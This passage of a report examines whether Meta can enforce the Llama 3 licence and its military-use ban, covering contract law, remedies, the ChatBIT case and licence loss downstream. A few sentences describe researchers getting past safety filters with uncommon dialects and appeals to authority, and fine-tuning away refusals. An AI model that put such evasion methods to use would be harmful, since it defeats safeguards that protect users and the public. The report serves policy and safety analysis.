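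A more recent ruling from the same federal district is better for Meta. Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for collecting Reddit posts as training data. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson held that copyright law did not displace Reddit's contract claim, and sent the case back to a California state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). The judge found that the duties in Reddit's user agreement went beyond copyright because they restricted methods of access and protected Reddit's technical infrastructure.

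The ruling is of limited help to Meta. People run Llama 3 on their own machines, so Meta has no infrastructure of its own to protect from them. The ruling also decided which court would hear the case, and Reddit (2026) itself argued in its motion that this question is separate from pre-emption as a defence. Anthropic may therefore be able to raise the defence again in state court.

### What a court could order

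Termination is Meta's easiest remedy because it does not require going to court. But it also ends the duty to follow the policy, because under section 6 only the disclaimer, the limit on Meta's liability, and the choice of California law and courts survive termination. If the weights are not protected by copyright, a former licensee who keeps using them breaks the promise to delete them but perhaps no other obligation.

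Meta would find damages difficult to prove. MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper* reported that Alsup, in the X case, quoted the California rule that a breach of contract "without damage is not actionable". Meta gives Llama 3 away, so it loses no fee when an army uses the model. It could claim harm to its reputation, but it would have to show that the breach caused the harm and put a figure on it. Meta's best claim to money may be under section 5(c), which requires licensees to cover third-party claims against Meta over the licensee's use. If the family of someone killed in a strike sued Meta, Meta could try to recover the cost from the licensee.

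An injunction would suit Meta better than damages, as it could order the licensee to stop the military use or delete the files. But courts do not often order people to perform contracts. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) describes a test of this remedy, in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio under an open-source licence for source code instead of money. A federal court returned the case to a state court, where it was awaiting trial in May 2024.

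Section 7 of the licence gives "the courts of California" exclusive jurisdiction. This helps Meta avoid the Second Circuit's approach to pre-emption, but not Judge Alsup's. The clause also leaves unclear whether "the courts of California" includes federal courts in the state, which matters because only federal courts hear copyright claims.

Anti-hacking law is unlikely to make the restrictions enforceable, because Meta has already given its users the whole model. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person with lawful access to a computer does not break the main federal anti-hacking statute merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose.

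### Three users who breach the military clause

Suppose three users use Llama 3 for planning drone attacks without Meta's permission. A US company accepts the licence and sells its tool to an army that Meta's exceptions don't cover. A hobbyist helps a militia, using a mirror copy that came without the licence. A researcher at a foreign military laboratory clicks "I Accept" and takes the files to work.

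| | US company | Hobbyist | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in the weights | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful, and local law may govern |
| Contract | Yes | Probably none | Arguable |
| Pre-emption | Claim probably survives | No contract claim to displace | Claim probably survives |
| Remedy | Termination, perhaps an injunction | Probably none without copyright | Little that Meta could enforce |

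Meta has a reasonable case against the company, which has assets in the United States and customers who might worry about a lawsuit. Its case against the hobbyist depends almost entirely on copyright. If copyright protects the weights, the hobbyist has been copying them without permission. Otherwise, Meta has no obvious claim, even if the project is dangerous.

The laboratory may have made a contract, but the licence binds an employer only if the person who accepts it has authority to act for the employer, and a junior researcher may lack that authority. US law also shields foreign states from many lawsuits. Even if Meta won, it would have to persuade the laboratory's country to enforce a Californian judgment against that country's armed forces.

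American developers have sought government help with foreign laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of breaking its terms by using fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called for coordinated action by industry and policymakers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent a similar complaint to a US House committee. Both companies run their models on their own servers and can at least close an account, but Meta cannot cut off access for someone who has the weights.

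### Statutes instead of licence terms

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. *Reddit v. Anthropic* makes contract claims look somewhat stronger, but it concerns a website's terms and does not settle the ownership of weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes the enforceability of open-weight licences as often limited and treats access to the weights as the more pressing concern.

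Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly. A statute binds hobbyists and companies whether or not they have accepted a licence, and voters have some say in what it forbids. Public authorities can also act where developers have not. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The developers' licences prohibited such images, but Henderson and Lemley found no suit by a developer against the people making them.

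California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to bind licensees by contract to preserve a model's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the contractual part will achieve much.

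The First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning some speech that a private licence can forbid, such as certain hate speech. The military clause is also harder to replace with a statute than the ban on fraud, because few governments would prohibit their own armed forces from using a language model.

Terms that may not be enforceable can still do harm, because careful people obey them and malicious people do not. Henderson and Lemley give the example of the Llama 3.2 ban on circumventing safety measures, which has no exception for good-faith research. A university team testing how easily the model's safeguards can be removed would break the rule, and its lawyers may advise against the test. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) also warns that licence restrictions can limit independent evaluation and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its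 weaknesses. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once threatened in its terms to pursue users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money. It removed the threat after complaints from researchers who were testing whether image generators reproduced protected images.

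## Whether Meta can detect and stop a breach

Meta can end a licence or go to court only if it learns of a breach. Meta says it has no access to the inputs or outputs of downloaded models, or to those of other companies' products built on Llama. Whoever runs the model decides where it runs and who can see the text. This lets a hospital use Llama 3 on patient records without sharing them with Meta, but it also lets a fraudster use the model without Meta seeing.

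### Hosted and downloaded models

A developer that runs its model on its own computers receives every prompt, so it can screen prompts automatically, limit the number of queries, or close the account of someone who breaks the rules. But Kevin Klyman's 2024 study for Stanford CRFM cites researchers who got past safety filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority, and others who removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it through the developer's own service. Some developers also make little use of these controls. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

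Many customers rent Llama from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft instead of downloading it. The cloud company may then be able to see the prompts, but Meta still cannot. Enforcing Meta's policy would fall to the cloud company, which has its own rules and also sells other developers' models. Amazon's service, for example, offered models from seven developers, all with different policies. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies filter prompts to enforce the developers' rules.

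| How the user gets the model | Who may see the prompts | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's servers | The developer | The developer closes the account |
| Llama 3 on a cloud company's servers | The cloud company | The cloud company closes the account, or Meta ends the licence |
| Llama 3 on the user's own machine | Only the user | Meta ends the licence, but the copy still works |

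Meta also cannot remotely shut down a copy of Llama 3. Nover points out in *Meta’s AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that developers who publish their models cannot provide the "kill switch" that a vetoed California bill would have required.

### ChatBIT

The best-known military use of Llama without Meta's permission became public because the people responsible wrote a paper about it. Reuters reported it on 1 November 2024, about five months after the paper appeared, in a story Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The paper has six authors, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA).

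*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model built to help with open-source intelligence. The term means intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and is unrelated to open-source software. Existing language models produced too many made-up facts for this work, so the team fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records that it had collected online.

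This kind of work is fairly inexpensive. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) cites the team's paper in describing low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The process doesn't require Meta's help or alert Meta that it is happening.

ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama model, on every measure in the paper. The measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues should do well on military questions by that standard, so the scores don't show that an analyst could rely on it. In an example Cheung cites from the paper, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna got it wrong. The team planned to extend the model from intelligence analysis to strategic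 planning, simulation training and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

Reports differ on which Llama model the team used. Dawn's version of the Reuters story gives "Llama 2 13B", and RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) repeats this. Another version, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* by Pomfret and Pang, adds that Meta released the model in February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. A third version, which OODA Loop preserves, has "an earlier Llama 13B", and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* also gives Llama-13B.

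In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues name the base model as "LLaMA-13B", which is from the first generation of Llama. It was not Llama 3, which has no 13-billion-parameter version.

The first LLaMA's licence also banned military use, so ChatBIT was outside Meta's terms whichever version the team used. Reuters did not report how the researchers obtained the weights, so it is unclear whether any of them accepted a licence.

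### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson said the alleged role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant because China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, said that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

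Pineau's comparison is only partly fair. Training a model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, but Meta had already done that training. Fine-tuning takes much less data, which is why a small team could attempt it. Still, the small dataset makes it doubtful that ChatBIT learned much that was new.

Meta also told Reuters that it took measures to prevent misuse. Nover wrote that Meta had taken "unspecified action against the developers", which goes further than the Reuters story. There is no report that Meta ended a licence, sued anyone or got the model withdrawn. If Meta had demanded that the researchers delete their copies, it could not have checked whether they did.

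A separate paper describes a clearer breach of the military clause. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2, whose policy contains the same clause as Llama 3's, to study how an aircraft can jam enemy radar, a form of electronic warfare. According to Cheung, Llama chose the general settings for the jamming and a second AI program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. In a simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by roughly 25 to 31 percent. Cheung also found work on Llama 2 at an institute of the arms maker NORINCO, where researchers wanted more realistic simulated troops for training exercises.

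Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". The cases support this for Chinese military research, and they probably understate the problem because they all come from published papers. Unlike academics, who publish to get credit for their work, an intelligence unit with a tool that works well has every reason to keep it secret.

Closed models do not fully solve the problem either. In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools on both proprietary and open-source models, including foreign ones.

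### How the terms get lost

The Chinese researchers could have read Meta's terms, but other users may never see them, because the terms reach downstream users only if everyone who redistributes the model passes them on.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often developers fail to do so. They collected licence information for 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for software that uses the more popular ones. They checked the code for commands that run a model, to exclude programs that only mention one in a comment, and found nearly 140,000 projects.

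The study found 362,424 links between a model and an application whose licences could be compared. In 35.5% of these, the application's licence conflicted with the model's, nearly always because the developer had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Licences written specially for AI models, many of which restrict uses as Meta's does, were lost most often, with only 0.4% kept in the application.

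Suppose a developer builds a translation tool on Llama 3 and publishes it under the MIT licence, a standard licence with no list of forbidden uses. A defence contractor who finds the tool on GitHub sees nothing about military use and may reasonably assume there is no restriction.

However, the 35.5% figure may overstate the problem. The developer can choose the MIT licence for their own code, as long as Meta's licence accompanies the model. Many such programs contain only the model's name and download the weights from Hugging Face when run. Meta requires people to accept its licence there, so the contractor might still see the military clause. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. The rate fell to 3.2% when Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Union's table of compatible licences, which was not designed for restrictions on how people use a model.

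Fine-tuned models are a more serious case, because they contain Meta's weights in altered form. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They compared the licences of 320,065 pairs, each made up of a model and the one it came from, and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences, including Llama 3's, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. Someone who downloads a Llama 3 descendant labelled Apache appears to have permission to use it for anything, but the person who chose the label had no power to grant that permission.

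Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But they studied licence labels and did not ask developers for their reasons, and carelessness would produce much the same pattern. The licence stayed the same in 85% of pairs. The study gives no separate rate for Llama 3.

A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether the licence text was present. It assembled 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application, and focused on those in which all three had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. These licences allow almost any use, and their main condition is that people keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

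Even so, 95.8% of the 4,077 models in this group lacked the full licence text. When a model had both the text and a notice, the notice was kept in only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%). Large companies did no better, and none of Meta's own models and datasets in the group included the full text.

The audit has no result for the Llama licence because it excluded licences that restrict uses. It is still relevant, since developers who do not copy a short notice are unlikely to take more care with Meta's licence and policy. But Meta's download form and its requirement to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" may make its terms harder to overlook.

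Neither of these studies measures prohibited uses. A developer who leaves Meta's licence out of a recipe app breaks the redistribution rules without using the model for war or fraud.

### The cost of a long list

Meta's policy prohibits many uses, although Meta may rarely be able to enforce it. Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded every distinct use they prohibited. He found 127 categories in total. Meta's policy had 44, tied with Stability AI's for the most among the open-weight developers. Klyman examined the Llama 2 policy, but Llama 3's has the same list.

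Developers differed widely in what they banned. Twenty-six prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven named weapons: Meta, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI.

Open-weight developers prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for closed developers. Klyman suggests that cost may be one reason. A closed developer that bans a use may have to build a filter, pay people to review cases and turn away customers. An open-weight developer that cannot enforce its rules against individual users avoids most of these costs when it adds a prohibition. A long list may also benefit the company by making it look responsible.

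The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the averages is small compared with the differences within each group, and the longest list, with 69 prohibitions, belonged to Anthropic, a closed developer. Klyman offers other explanations, such as the standard lists in the licences that many open-weight developers reuse.

Undefined terms in the policy might also lead careful users to choose another model. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. The policy forbids uses related to operating "heavy machinery" but doesn't define the term, so Meta could plausibly claim a breach.

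### Who obeys without enforcement

That caution is also the best argument for the policy. Klyman expects most companies to comply because of the legal risk, even if the developer never sues, and wrote in an earlier post for Stanford CRFM that restrictions can have "a dissuasive effect regardless of enforcement". A large company has lawyers who read licences, and its customers or investors may ask whether it has the right to use the software it depends on. Most individual users don't want to make the things the policy forbids.

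Meta's exceptions for defence work offer some support for this view. Lockheed Martin would have had little need for permission to use Llama for military purposes if it had been willing to ignore the ban.

A clearer example comes from *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of language models built from scratch in Japan. The team wanted to use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages with high educational value. Its makers had used Llama 3 to rate a sample of pages, then trained a smaller program on the ratings to sort the rest. The Japanese team worried that Meta's licence might therefore attach conditions to their own models, such as the naming rule.

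The team rebuilt the collection to avoid the risk. They had Qwen3-32B, a model under the Apache 2.0 licence, rate the same 450,000 pages, and trained a new sorting program on its ratings. They then ran the program over 24.5 billion pages, which took 128 high-end graphics processors about a day and a half. Meta had not threatened the team or, as far as anyone has reported, contacted them.

The terms that worried the team did not concern dangerous uses, so the example shows that careful organisations take Meta's licence seriously, but not that the military clause has prevented any harm. Klyman also doubts that such policies change how the average individual behaves. The argument from legal risk hardly applies to a military laboratory in a country where Meta could not enforce a judgment.

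### Two views from 2026

The Japanese team released its own models under Apache 2.0, with no restrictions on use. Liu and colleagues argue that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore the licence, while people who want to obey it have to work out what a vague prohibition covers. The restrictions could therefore discourage useful work without stopping misuse. Custom licences also create legal and administrative costs, because each one is different and has to be read separately. The team still asks users to respect human rights and check the model's output, but treats this as an ethical responsibility separate from the licence.

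ChatBIT and the robotics example both fit this argument. But a developer that drops its restrictions loses whatever influence those restrictions have over companies, and it can no longer end the licence of a company it catches using the model for fraud. Dropping them was an easier choice for a team whose main aims were openness and letting others reproduce its work.

Chae and colleagues argue for the opposite approach: making the acceptable use policy part of the licence and adding a model card with more information about safety, including which other models influenced the training. They found that only 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to an acceptable use policy. More than 60% used permissive licences, which leave little room for one.

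They accept that open-weight developers often have no practical way to monitor how people use a model or to remedy a breach, so they want others to help. Hosting sites would make users acknowledge the safety information before downloading and would remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Communities would report obvious violations.

Llama 3 already has many of these measures, including a policy built into the licence and an address for reports. Llama 2's licence also incorporated its policy, but the AVIC researchers still used the model for electronic warfare. The most useful addition would probably be removal by hosting sites, which could take down a model derived from Llama 3 and made for fraud even if Meta did nothing. But Klyman notes that Hugging Face and GitHub have struggled to enforce their own rules across thousands of models. Removal also does not affect copies that people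 have already downloaded.

Chae and colleagues also propose long-term studies of whether models with better documentation and licences are misused less. Those studies would need a reasonably complete count of misuse, which is hard to get when only the user can see what a downloaded model is doing.
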